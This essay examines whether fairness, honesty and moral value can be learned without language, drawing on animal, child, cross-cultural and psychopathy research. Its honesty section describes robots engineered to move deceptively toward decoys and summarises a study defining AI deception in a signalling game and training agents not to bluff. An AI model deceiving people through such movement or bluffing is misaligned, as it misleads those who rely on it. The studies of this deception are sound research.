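Animals refused more often when they could see better food, but a partner receiving the better food made no clear further difference. This favours the explanation that animals refuse because they are disappointed, rather than because they object to unequal treatment. However, the estimate of the partner's effect is uncertain enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction, and the analysis excluded studies of dogs, many of which had reported that dogs object to unequal treatment.

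The usual test may also be a poor one. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that in the ultimatum game, a standard bargaining experiment with people, a player who rejects a low offer leaves both players with nothing. But when a monkey throws away its cucumber, its neighbour still has a grape. This widens the gap between them, so an animal that disliked inequality might do better to eat the cucumber.

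Aristotle's explanation may be wrong even if no other animal objects to unequal shares, since human infants react to them before they can speak. Ritov and colleagues suggest instead that humans have depended unusually heavily on cooperation, or that comparing one's own treatment with somebody else's takes more memory and reasoning than most animals have.

### Shares in different societies

Ritov and colleagues note that in every culture studied so far, children have given up rewards to avoid getting less than somebody else. The largest comparison is *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake et al., 2015). One child in each pair could accept or reject a division of sweets, and if the child rejected it, neither got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected divisions that gave them less than their partner. Older children also rejected divisions that gave them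 more, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda.

In the other four societies, someone trying to learn about fairness by watching children protest would see plenty of objections to getting too little and hardly any to getting too much. The learner could conclude that the rule is "don't give me less", which a selfish child could agree with.

Societies also differ on whether people who contribute more deserve more. In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello (2015) had pairs of children earn rewards together and then divide them. German children divided the rewards in proportion to what each child had contributed. Samburu children, from a herding society in Kenya where elders have most of the authority, ignored contributions. Children from a partly hunter-gatherer community in Namibia gave contributions only a little weight and divided the rewards more equally.

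These differences may begin very early. *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution* (Meristo and Zeidler, 2022) tested 54 infants aged 12 to 20 months, who watched an orange circle carry two strawberries to two triangles. Swedish infants looked longer when one triangle got both strawberries. Samburu infants looked longer when each triangle got one, as if they expected an unequal division. Infants from the Kikuyu, a larger Kenyan group with a less strict social hierarchy than the Samburu, looked about equally long at both outcomes.

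Meristo and Zeidler think that Samburu infants often see divisions that look unequal but even out over long relationships. An infant who cannot keep track of those relationships would see only that one person got more. If so, reciprocity can be hard to learn by watching, even when every exchange is visible, because the observer has to remember who gave what to whom, possibly for years.

The study was small, with about ten Samburu infants in each condition, and rural Kenyan infants are less used to screens than Swedish ones. But if the result holds up, it counts against the idea that all infants start out expecting equal shares and continue to expect them. It also shows a limit of learning from what people usually do. Infants in a society that regularly gave girls less food might come to expect that too, but the accuracy of their expectation wouldn't make the division fair.

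### Whether other languages have a word for it

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that "fair" has no exact equivalent in other languages and that the concept is specific to English-speaking culture. The economist Bart Wilson has used her argument against colleagues who attribute the results of bargaining experiments to a preference for fairness. In his view, they read an English word into behaviour that may have other explanations.

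One reply is that speakers of other languages complain about much the same things. Surian and colleagues begin their article with a little girl on her way to kindergarten who shouts "*Non è giusto!*" because her teacher has favourites. They translate this as "It is not fair!" When asked why a teacher shouldn't have favourites, she says the other children will feel bad. *Giusto* has a broader meaning than "fair", since Italians also use it for a correct answer to a sum, but she still used it to object to favouritism.

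Wierzbicka could accept this, because her claim is about the exact range of the English word "fair", which people apply to equal slices of cake, honest games, reasonable prices and impartial judges. An Italian speaker may recognise what is wrong when any of these is missing, without thinking of them as one kind. If so, the English word groups the cases in a particular way, and a learner without it might form several narrower concepts. German speakers have borrowed "fair" from English, which suggests that they had no word with quite the same meaning, but also that people can learn the concept without growing up with it.

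Wilson's complaint also applies to infant research. The looking times show only that the infants expected each giraffe to get one toy. English-speaking adults call it unfair when one giraffe gets both, so they may describe the infants as noticing unfairness. But a learner could pass all these tests with separate expectations about equal shares, rewards for work and waiting times, without connecting those expectations to each other.

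### Six coins

Six identical coins lie between Tom and Ines. In one film, each takes three. In another, Tom takes four and Ines takes two. Neither film shows whether the division is fair, because that depends on what happened before. The verdicts in the table assume that nothing else about Tom and Ines's situation matters.

| Hidden fact | 3–3 | 4–2 to Tom | Where the fact comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
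| They found the coins together | Fair | Unfair | Earlier footage |
| The coins are pay for a job, and Tom worked twice as long | Unfair to Tom | Fair | Earlier footage |
| Tom has had nothing to eat today, and Ines has | Less fair | Fair | Earlier footage |
| Last week, Ines had six coins and gave Tom only two | Generous of Tom | Fair | Footage from last week |
| Tom owned all the coins | Unfair, unless he chose to share | Unfair, unless he chose to share | A right |
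| They agreed to draw lots for two of the coins, and Tom won | Unfair to Tom, unless he gives up his prize | Fair | An agreement |

The case of the unequal work is close to the experiment with the stickers. If Tom worked for two hours and Ines for one, he did two thirds of the work by time, which would give him four of the six coins. A camera could record the hours, but it would be less help in deciding whether to divide the coins by hours. If Ines got as much done in one hour as Tom did in two, people who care about results would favour three coins each, while people who care about effort might still favour four for Tom. If Samburu children divided the coins as they did in the experiment, they would ignore both results and effort.

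Last week's footage also needs some interpretation. It shows Ines keeping four coins and giving Tom two, but she may have owed him nothing, or he may have been paying off a debt.

Ownership is harder to show on film. Earlier footage might show Tom taking the coins out of his pocket, but it would look the same if he had stolen them. Footage from further back would show the coins passing from one person to another, and the observer would have to know which handovers were sales, gifts, loans or thefts. These differ in who had a right to the coins, and property rights exist, as David Hume argued, because people share a convention of respecting them. An observer who had learned the convention could often work out from the footage who owned the coins, but without it they would see only who was holding them.

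In the last case, a camera could record Tom and Ines each drawing a straw, and Tom drawing the longer one, but the recording wouldn't show whether they were drawing for the coins or to decide who would wash up. The draw settles who gets the coins only because they both agreed beforehand that it would. If Tom had drawn the straws by himself and announced that he had won, Ines would have no reason to accept the result, even if the draw was random.

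They could have made this agreement without speaking. If Ines points at two of the coins and holds out the straws, and Tom nods and takes one, they have probably agreed. An observer would still have to understand that a nod can commit someone to a result they may not like. If they agreed aloud, a silent film would show them talking but not why Tom got more, which one sentence from the soundtrack would explain.

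The facts can also support different divisions. Suppose Tom worked twice as long, but Ines has had nothing to eat. Tom's longer work is a reason to give him four coins, Ines's hunger is a reason to give her more than two, and three each might be a reasonable compromise. An observer who had seen many such divisions could learn how people in that town usually settle them, and so predict what Tom and Ines will do. But if Ines asked why the custom is fair to someone who is hungry, Tom could not answer her by showing her more footage of people following it.

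## Honesty

Tom could also get four of the six coins by telling Ines that he worked for two hours when he worked for only one. Footage of him working would show that his statement was false, but not that he was lying, because he may have misread the clock.

People use "honest" for several things, and one can be present without the others. "I worked for two hours" is true if Tom worked for two hours, whatever he believes. Accuracy is how closely a source's reports match the facts, so a clock can be accurate, though we wouldn't call it honest. Tom avoids lying if he never says what he believes to be false in order to make someone believe it. He could still deceive Ines, for example by saying "I arrived at nine and left at eleven" when he slept for half that time. As a character trait, honesty is a settled tendency not to lie or deceive, even when doing so would be to the person's advantage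 and nobody would find out. It does not guarantee accuracy, since an honest man with a slow watch will often be wrong about the time.

### Three elements of a lie

In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. A statement with only one or two of these could still be a lie to some degree. Coleman and Kay wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of elements present or absent, and asked people whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree.

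*Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha, 2020) adapted the stories for Indonesian speakers. The table gives the average answers of 102 people on a scale from 1 (certainly not a lie) to 7 (certainly a lie).

| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who ate a cake says he didn't | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.89 |
| A guest calls a dismal party "terrific" to be polite, not expecting the hostess to believe it | Yes | Yes | No | 5.25 |
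| A boy off to play video games tells his mother he is going past the cookie shop, not knowing it has moved | Yes | No | Yes | 5.05 |
| A nurse mixes up two charts and names the wrong operation | Yes | No | No | 4.59 |
| A girl who wants to miss a test says she is ill, then finds that she is | No | Yes | Yes | 3.27 |
| A woman asked if she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week says he has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she met him last night | No | No | Yes | 3.22 |
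| A man with a football ticket calls in sick, and his slight stomach ache turns out to be poisoning | No | Yes | No | 1.63 |
| A chess player truthfully says who moved a piece | No | No | No | 1.24 |

hellog's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016) quotes Coleman and Kay's conclusion that English speakers, when judging whether something was a lie, gave the most weight to whether the speaker believed the statement was false, then to the intention to deceive, and the least to whether it was actually false. The order was different in the Indonesian answers. On average, stories with a false statement scored 3.1 points higher than stories without one, compared with a difference of 1.4 points for an intention to deceive and 0.7 for believed falsity.

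Each combination had only one story, so details of the plots could explain part of this. Some Indonesians thought the nurse had pretended to know the answer, and the man with the football ticket did have a stomach ache, so he may have half believed he was ill. But the nurse's score is far above the 1.94 to 2.97 that Adha reports for American, Arab and Hungarian respondents, who mostly saw an honest mistake.

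The woman with the ex-boyfriend misleads with a true statement. She isn't lying under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which requires a liar to say something she believes to be false. She is still trying to deceive, though someone who checked each of her sentences against the facts would find nothing wrong.

### An argument that honesty needs language

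Someone who thinks people can learn honesty only through language could argue from four premises:

1. Honesty concerns what people assert.
2. Asserting something requires words or other symbols.
3. To judge whether an assertion is honest, an observer needs to know what the speaker believes as well as the facts.
4. Beliefs are invisible.

If the first two premises are true, language is part of what honesty is, and nothing would be honest or dishonest in a world without symbols. The other two suggest that observers also need someone to describe the speaker's beliefs to them in language.

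The second premise is true almost by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that making a statement requires conventional signs. These don't have to be spoken, since people can also lie with a nod, smoke signals or Morse code. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror committed perjury by not raising his hand in response to questions, which counted as answering no. A silent film would show him sitting in a chair, but not that he was lying.

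The first premise is much weaker. A man who wears a police uniform to get into a building hasn't asserted anything, but few people would call him honest. Someone can also fake a limp, wear a wedding ring when unmarried or, in an example from Kant, try to catch a thief by packing a bag as if leaving on holiday. These are all attempts to deceive, but none is a lie on the traditional definition. That encyclopedia defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

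### False alarms and hidden food

Animals mislead each other without language. Siberian jays give warning calls when they see a perched predator. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) reports that intruding neighbours sometimes give these calls when there is no predator, to get at food. Drongos use false alarms to steal food from another species, pied babblers, according to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*. Capuchin monkeys give false alarms to members of their own species, but *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) notes that listeners frequently ignore calls made when there is food to compete for.

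None of these animals needs to intend to make another animal believe something. A capuchin might call simply because calling has brought it food before. Scrub-jays seem more calculating. When another bird is watching, they prefer to hide food in the shade, behind barriers or far away, and they may move it once the watcher has gone (*Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays*). But *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, a study of a related species, casts doubt on whether such birds take account of what a rival can see and what it wants. In any case, hiding food from a thief, like locking a door, isn't dishonest.

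Animals can also learn whom to trust. When Cunha and Griesser played recorded warnings to breeding jays, the birds fled sooner and stayed away longer if the caller was a former group member than if it was a neighbour or a stranger.

An observer could also distinguish deceivers from nervous birds. A nervous jay should raise false alarms about equally often whether or not another bird has food. If nearly all of a jay's false alarms come when there is food to steal, they probably aren't honest mistakes. The observer can notice this pattern without words, though it needs to hear many calls and could still be wrong about any one of them.

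### Robots that hide their goals

Engineers have built deception into the way robots move. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes three methods by Anca Dragan and colleagues. An exaggerating robot moves so that an observer thinks it is heading for a decoy. A switching robot keeps changing which goal it appears to be heading for. An ambiguous robot makes all possible goals look equally likely for as long as it can.

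*Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) tested three deceptive strategies in a simulation with two targets. The exaggerating robot approached the false target and then turned to the real one. The switching robot zigzagged between the two. The ambiguous robot stayed at an equal distance from both until it was close. In other versions, the robot went back to the other target at the last moment, and this variety helped it keep deceiving people over several rounds. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) uses a similar method with a moving decoy.

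These tricks work because observers assume that movement is roughly efficient, as they do when they infer that Alice prefers the bakery. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) reports that exaggerated motion deceives people more than ambiguous motion. This makes sense because the exaggerating robot gives the observer a false belief, while the ambiguous robot leaves the observer without a firm belief. The difference resembles that between giving a false answer and declining to answer, and a learner could discover it by watching where people go to meet the robot.

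### A definition based on behaviour

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a formal definition of deception that doesn't mention language. They illustrate it with a game in which a signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak 10%, and only the signaller knows which it is. The signaller defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this and decides whether to attack.

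The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent leaves it alone, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. If a weak signaller retreats, it reveals its weakness, so the opponent attacks and the signaller gets 1 point. If it defends, the opponent takes it for a strong one and leaves it alone, so it gets 2. The signaller therefore does best by always defending.

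When a weak signaller defends, it meets all three conditions for deception:

- The opponent has a false belief. It acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak.
- The signaller intentionally causes the opponent's decision. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points.
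- The signaller does not itself believe that it is strong.

"Belief" and "intention" here refer only to what the agents do and what they would do in other circumstances. An observer who sees a signaller defend and its opponent leave can't tell whether the signaller was bluffing. Knowing how strong the signaller is and seeing what it does when nobody can attack would help, much as watching the shopkeeper serve tourists would.

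Sahbane and colleagues also trained signallers not to deceive. One method ignored the signaller's influence on the opponent during training. This stopped the bluffing, but it failed in a second game, where the signaller could earn points only by telling the other player about a number. A signaller trained this way had no reason to tell the other player anything. The other method rejected candidate policies that met the definition of deception, and the signaller learned to report the number truthfully.

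So a machine can learn not to deceive without any text. But the researchers wrote the definition into the checker, which also had access to the true number and tested every possible situation. Someone watching real people has none of these advantages.

### Whether belief always matters

The third premise fits English speakers' judgments of lies better than Indonesian speakers'. *Cooperation in Online Conversations* reports that among the Mopan, a Maya people, a false statement breaks the rules of conversation whether or not the speaker believed it. Children learning that norm would need to understand the statement and check the facts, but they could ignore the speaker's state of mind.

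Infants seem able to detect false labels. In 2003, Melissa Koenig and Catharine Echols reported that 16-month-olds looked longer at a person who called familiar objects by the wrong names than at one who named them correctly. The infants needed to know some words to notice the errors, and their reaction does not show that they can distinguish a liar from someone who is confused.

A listener may not need to distinguish lies from mistakes to decide whose word to rely on. A neighbour who is always wrong about the bus times is no more use than one who lies about them. But the distinction matters when deciding whom to blame and when predicting what the neighbour will say when he has nothing to gain.

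### Learning that others can be mistaken

People can't see a belief directly, but they can often see how someone came to hold it. Suppose Tom looks into an empty biscuit tin, then nods when Ines points at it and rubs her stomach. Anyone who saw him look inside has good reason to think he is deceiving her. To understand what he is doing to Ines, the observer must also grasp that she can hold a false belief and will act on it, an ability psychologists call false-belief understanding.

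Children usually show this understanding by the age of four or five. In the best-known false-belief test, Sally puts an object in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Deaf children of hearing parents often learn to sign late, and *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews decades of research on how they do on such tests. In one study, late signers with an average age of nine passed an average of 1.44 out of three tests, compared with 2.73 for deaf children with another deaf signer at home and 2.52 for hearing preschoolers. The two groups of deaf signers had similar ages, non-verbal intelligence and current language ability, so deafness and current language skills don't easily explain the gap between them, but early conversation might.

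Woolfe, Want and Siegal, in *Signposts to Development*, found that late signers had a deficit even on picture-based tests that needed little language, so they probably don't fail only because they misunderstand the questions. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* similarly reports that deaf children did better if they had larger vocabularies and understood sentences like "she thinks that it's raining".

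Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed two groups of deaf people in Nicaragua over two years for *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009). The older group had created a simple sign language after meeting at a new school in the 1970s, and the younger group had developed it into a fuller one. Pyers and Senghas asked both groups to describe short videos and to complete picture stories about false beliefs. Tager-Flusberg explains in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (2011) that only people who used signs for mental states such as "think" and "know" passed, and all of them were in the younger group. Two years later, many of the older signers had learned such signs and passed too. They were already adults with plenty of social experience when first tested, so their improvement is hard to attribute to age or to watching people for longer.

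Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four adult homesigners in Nicaragua, deaf people who had only their own gestures. The comparison groups were six of the older signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

In one test, each participant chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four cookies, and then discovered that the four cookies were fake. The participant won money for predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. In the other test, a matchbox turned out to contain a key, and the participant had to predict whether a newcomer would pair the box with something to light or something to unlock.

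| | Predicted the cookie mistake | Predicted the matchbox mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Signers of the new language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Everyone who failed predicted that the newcomer would act on the truth and choose the two real cookies or the lock. The homesigners had no trouble working out what another person could see.

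But only four homesigners were tested, and half or more of the Spanish speakers also failed each test, despite having heard a full language from birth. If homesigners were as likely to pass as the Spanish speakers, all four would still fail the cookie test about 6% of the time and the matchbox test about 15% of the time. Another possible problem, which Gagne and Coppola mention, is that the experimenters were hearing. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, so the homesigners may have expected the newcomer to know about the fake cookies.

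Tests that track eye movements need no instructions. Meristo and Surian describe one in which a mouse hides from a cat, then changes its hiding place while the cat is away. All ten hearing toddlers looked first at the exit the cat would use if it still believed the mouse was in the old place, but none of the ten toddlers with hearing loss did. When the cat's belief was true, the two groups did equally well.

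This would be strong evidence if the method were reliable, but in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 two-year-olds with a similar, well-known task and found no evidence that they anticipated what someone would do. Oddly, in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024) found that children with cochlear implants did better than chance on a test told in words but not on two wordless ones. Perhaps they had learned to reason about beliefs through sentences and could not easily do so without them.

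The evidence suggests that language contributes a lot to explicit reasoning about false beliefs, and that years of watching people may not replace it. Sign language works as well as speech. Unlike the experiments with silent video, these studies suggest that a lack of language can impair the understanding of false beliefs itself, not just the learning of words such as "think". Their implications for honesty are less clear, because they did not test whether a homesigner resents being misled or learns to avoid a trader who cheats. Tager-Flusberg also expects that the Nicaraguan adults who failed could still track beliefs in a less explicit way.

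### How children use "lie"

Children can identify lies before they agree with adults about what is wrong with lying. Vendetti, Kamawar and Andrews (2019), in *Theory of Mind and Preschoolers’ Understanding of Misdeed and Politeness Lies*, told stories to 99 four- and five-year-olds. The four-year-olds distinguished lies from true statements better than chance, but they didn't judge the lies to be worse or punish them more. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* (2026) summarises other studies in which four-year-olds did think better of people who told the truth. The results may differ because some of the lies in Vendetti and colleagues' stories were meant to spare somebody's feelings.

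Children also come to care more about intentions. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* describes a study of American children aged 3 to 13, who blamed people less for unintentional false claims than for deliberate lies. The older children paid more attention to the speaker's intentions and less to the falsehood. It would make sense for children to start with falsehood, which they can sometimes check by looking, and to give more weight to intentions as they understand other people's minds better.

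### What a learner without words would miss

A learner without language could still acquire part of honesty. For example, if people got annoyed whenever a robot's movements sent them to the wrong place, the robot could learn to move in ways that didn't mislead them. It could also learn which people and machines give unreliable signals.

Sincerity would be harder to ground in perception, because it is about meaning what one says. Suppose a student tells the dean that she did not copy her essay, when she knows he has proof that she did. She deceives nobody, and doesn't expect to. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a lie, but hardly anyone would call it sincere. A learner that looked only for false beliefs would miss the insincerity.

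Candour means volunteering what someone would want to know. A man selling a car may know that the brakes are worn and not tell the buyer. A doctor may also keep quiet when her patient's employer asks about his health, but she isn't being dishonest, because she has promised confidentiality. Silent film of the two conversations would not show which silence was dishonest.

People also permit some falsehoods. An actor who says he is dying does not mean the audience to believe it. A bluff at cards fits the formal definition of deception, but players accept it as part of the game. A learner could notice that audiences applaud actors and that card players rarely resent a bluff, and so treat theatres and card tables as exceptions.

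In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a servant tells an unwelcome visitor, "Madam is not at home." If both understand this as a polite way of saying that she doesn't want to see the visitor, the servant isn't lying. If he says it to a police officer who takes it literally, he may well be lying. The difference depends on how each listener understands the sentence.

### Assertions without the facts

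A model trained on text has access to many assertions, and to arguments about which of them were lies, but it often lacks the facts needed to check them. If a restaurant review says that the soup was cold, the text seldom includes independent evidence about the soup. Without it, the model can notice when two reviews contradict each other but can't tell which is right.

A language model can learn about some lies from news stories and court reports, which describe both what someone said and what later turned out to be true. But these are mostly lies that were discovered. Successful lies and honest mistakes both appear in the training text as ordinary statements. The model may therefore learn how people talk about dishonesty without being able to recognise it in a new review.

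If a restaurant review says the soup was cold, camera footage of steam rising from the soup would be good evidence that the review is false, provided the learner can read the review. Evidence of a motive, such as the reviewer owning the restaurant across the street, would also help the learner judge whether he was lying.

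## Values that rest on feeling and values that exist by agreement

Care for those who suffer seems to rest on experiences like pain. A diner who burns his tongue on hot soup doesn't need to be told that it hurts, or that this is bad. Promises, property and rights, like debts, seem to exist because people agree on them. The diner owes the restaurant for the soup, but he can't feel the debt, and he would owe nothing if people had no practice of buying and selling.

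### The badness of pain

A child who scrapes her knee feels pain and wants it to stop, whether or not she has a word for it. Interoception lets her group a scraped knee with a burnt tongue and a stomach ache, which look nothing alike. When another child falls and cries, empathy lets her connect what she sees with what she once felt, and so extend the group to other people's injuries.

A learner can find out from text what causes pain, how people in pain behave and what they will give up to avoid it. Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone who knew all this would still gain new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what there is reason to do, when she first felt pain. His argument follows Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black and white, and who seems to learn something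 when she first sees red.

One objection is that she had already read that pain is bad, so she has only learned the same fact in a new way, like someone who reads that a lake is cold and then jumps in. If so, text can teach that pain is bad, and a learner who had only read about pain could still sort cruel acts from kind ones, though the learner would be taking other people's word for what makes the cruel acts cruel.

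Another objection is that some patients report feeling pain without finding it unpleasant, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Pain for Ethicists* notes. Someone whose first pain was like that might learn nothing about why pain is bad. Many philosophers conclude that pain is bad only because people dislike it, not because of how it feels. Kahane argues in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* that this doesn't follow, because even if pain is bad only when people dislike it, what is bad about it may still be how it feels. The dispute matters less for a learner than it seems to, because she would have to undergo either the feeling or the dislike to know it at first hand.

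Mitchell (2019), in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition*, contrasts unpleasant pains with thoughts, which helps to show what text might lack. A thought can have the same content as an unpleasant pain, for example that something bad is happening in one's foot, without being bad to have. A man with a numb foot may learn from an X-ray that it is broken, yet feel no pain.

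### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. *When Pain Isn't Painful* points out that they lack pain itself, not just its unpleasantness. Pictures of bodily damage still distress them, according to *Pain suffering and the self*, which suggests that people can care about others' pain without having felt pain themselves. CNRS's *Can we share a pain we never felt* (2009) summarises a brain-imaging study in which two regions of these patients' brains, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, responded normally to the sight of pain.

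Similar regions are active when most people are in pain themselves, but this doesn't show that the patients know what pain is like. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions that these regions may respond to anything important. The patients also used parts of the prefrontal cortex, perhaps because they were working out how the other person felt. In the paper's own experiment, hypnosis that dulled people's pain also weakened their brains' responses to pain in others, so for most people, feeling pain and responding to it in others are probably connected.

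The patients have presumably felt fear, grief and nausea, and they have heard others talk about pain all their lives. Their cases show that someone can care about pain without having felt it, but not that a being with no feelings could. In the Science News article *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, pain researcher Marco Loggia asked how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. A plausible answer is that people draw on the most similar feelings they have had.

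Having felt a lot of pain does not make people care more, either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that people with such injuries scored lower than healthy people on concern for others and on seeing things from another person's point of view. The article concludes that chronic pain makes people less inclined to help, though the loss of sensation may also have affected the scores.

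A torturer may know exactly how pain feels and how bad it is for his victim, and carry on for that reason. It is clearer to say that he has the concept of cruelty but lacks concern for his victim than to say, as some philosophers do, that he doesn't fully understand the suffering. They hold that anyone who fully understood another person's suffering would be against it, but if caring is part of what they mean by full understanding, no torturer could be a counterexample.

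### Psychopathy and moral knowledge

Psychopathic people seem to be the obvious example of people who know right from wrong but don't care. Psychologists use the term "psychopathy" for a group of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of guilt.

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. One dilemma was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. All three groups were less willing to cause harm through physical contact than by impersonal means such as flipping a switch, and answers did not differ significantly between groups. The psychopathic offenders also scored about as high as the others on a questionnaire about matters such as keeping promises and not stealing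 (276, versus 286 for the healthy men).

The researchers conclude that psychopaths know what is right but "simply don't care". They did not measure caring, but inferred its absence mainly from the men's crimes and flat emotional responses, including a stress test in which the psychopathic offenders' levels of the hormone cortisol did not rise. However, many of the other offenders had also committed murder or sexual offences, and a man can stay calm under stress and still care when someone else gets hurt.

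The evidence that psychopathic offenders know right from wrong has weaknesses too. Fourteen people is a small group, and in four of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others, the psychopathic offenders were 20–40% more willing to accept the harm. The question was also "Would you…?", which is about what someone would do, not whether it is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people's answers to these two questions can differ.

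Larger samples also suggest that any deficit is small. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either.

Levy (2013) objects in *Psychopaths and blame* that people can know what others call wrong without having moral knowledge. The objection is to *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, in which 109 offenders sorted bad acts into those that are wrong whatever the rules say and those that are wrong only because of a rule. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. But the researchers had told them that half the acts belonged in each group, and had asked what most people would think. An anthropologist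 could answer such questions about a society whose morality she rejects. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, and Levy suspects that psychopathic offenders had learned how other people use moral words without sharing their beliefs. One could suspect the same of text-only models, since they learn from other people's moral talk.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an attempt to separate the two kinds of knowledge by asking some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy is associated with differences in both kinds of judgment.

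The best sign that feeling contributes to what people know comes from *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015). In three studies, psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but hardly affected judgements about physically harming them. Adults constantly tell children not to hit, but to see what is wrong with frightening someone, a person may have to rely more on feeling a little of their fear.

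All this assumes that psychopathic people have less empathy than others, which researchers dispute. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster* summarises Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues' 2025 review of 66 studies with 5,711 participants, in which 89% of the 1,672 results showed no significant link between psychopathy and empathy. But *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits both in sharing other people's feelings and in identifying them. If Larsen and colleagues are right, studying psychopathic people can't show us what someone without empathy would know about morality.

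### Disgust and purity

Some studies have found that psychopathic people care less than others about harm and fairness but about as much about loyalty, authority and purity. Marshall and colleagues also mention a study that found less concern in all five areas. If the first pattern is real, it fits the idea that concern about harm rests on empathy while concern about purity rests on disgust.

Disgust doesn't require language, since a baby will spit out something bitter without having learned a rule about food. But people's ideas of purity also cover many things that aren't physically disgusting. Marshall and colleagues give the example of throwing away a Bible, which looks like throwing away any other book, so a learner has to know what the book is before she can feel that anything is wrong.

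Disgust is also a poor guide to which acts are wrong. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under hypnosis learned to feel disgust at a neutral word and then condemned wrongdoing more severely, though the word had nothing to do with how bad the acts were. A medical student may feel sick at her first operation, though the surgeon is doing nothing wrong. Pain is different, because the pain itself is a large part of what makes causing it bad.

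### Hume's two farmers

David Hume distinguished natural virtues from artificial ones. He thought that people would help those in misery even if they had no duty to, because their humanity would move them, and that a father is naturally inclined to care for his children. He considered keeping promises artificial, because people would have no motive to do it without a sense of duty.

Hume argues in *Of the obligation of promises* that a promise would make no sense before people had conventions, even if they could read each other's minds. If promises were natural, some act of the mind would have to create the obligation. It can't be deciding to do something, since people may change their plans, or wanting to do it, since people also promise things they would rather not do. It can't be willing the action either, because the will affects only the present and a promise concerns the future. That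 leaves willing the obligation itself, which Hume thinks is impossible because obligations depend on our feelings of approval and disapproval, and nobody can change those just by willing it.

To explain how promises arose, he describes two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together, but neither is fond of the other, and whoever helps first can't count on help in return. So each works alone, and both lose their harvests. They need a sign that lets a farmer stake his reputation on helping tomorrow, so that nobody will trust him again if he doesn't.

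An observer without language could learn much about such a practice by noticing that a certain handshake usually comes before help, and that people shun those who shake hands but don't turn up. Hidden thoughts matter less here than in lying. According to Hume, a farmer who gives his word while secretly planning to break it is still bound, unless he is obviously joking.

People who reject Hume's theory of obligation can also reject his conclusion. T. M. Scanlon argued that it can be wrong to lead someone to rely on you and then let them down, even without a practice of promising. If he is right, a learner could understand much of what is wrong with breaking a promise by seeing someone wait for help that never comes.

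### X counts as Y

In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle gives a more general account of things that exist by agreement. He says they have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper (X) counts as twenty euros (Y) in a shop in Italy (C). The paper can be used to buy things only because people accept it as money, unlike a knife, which cuts because of its shape and hardness.

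These facts can build on each other. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence may count as making a promise, making the promise as entering a contract, and entering the contract as getting married. These facts also give people rights and duties, which are reasons to act regardless of what they feel like doing. Someone who has promised to give a lecture has a reason to get up even if he would prefer to stay in bed.

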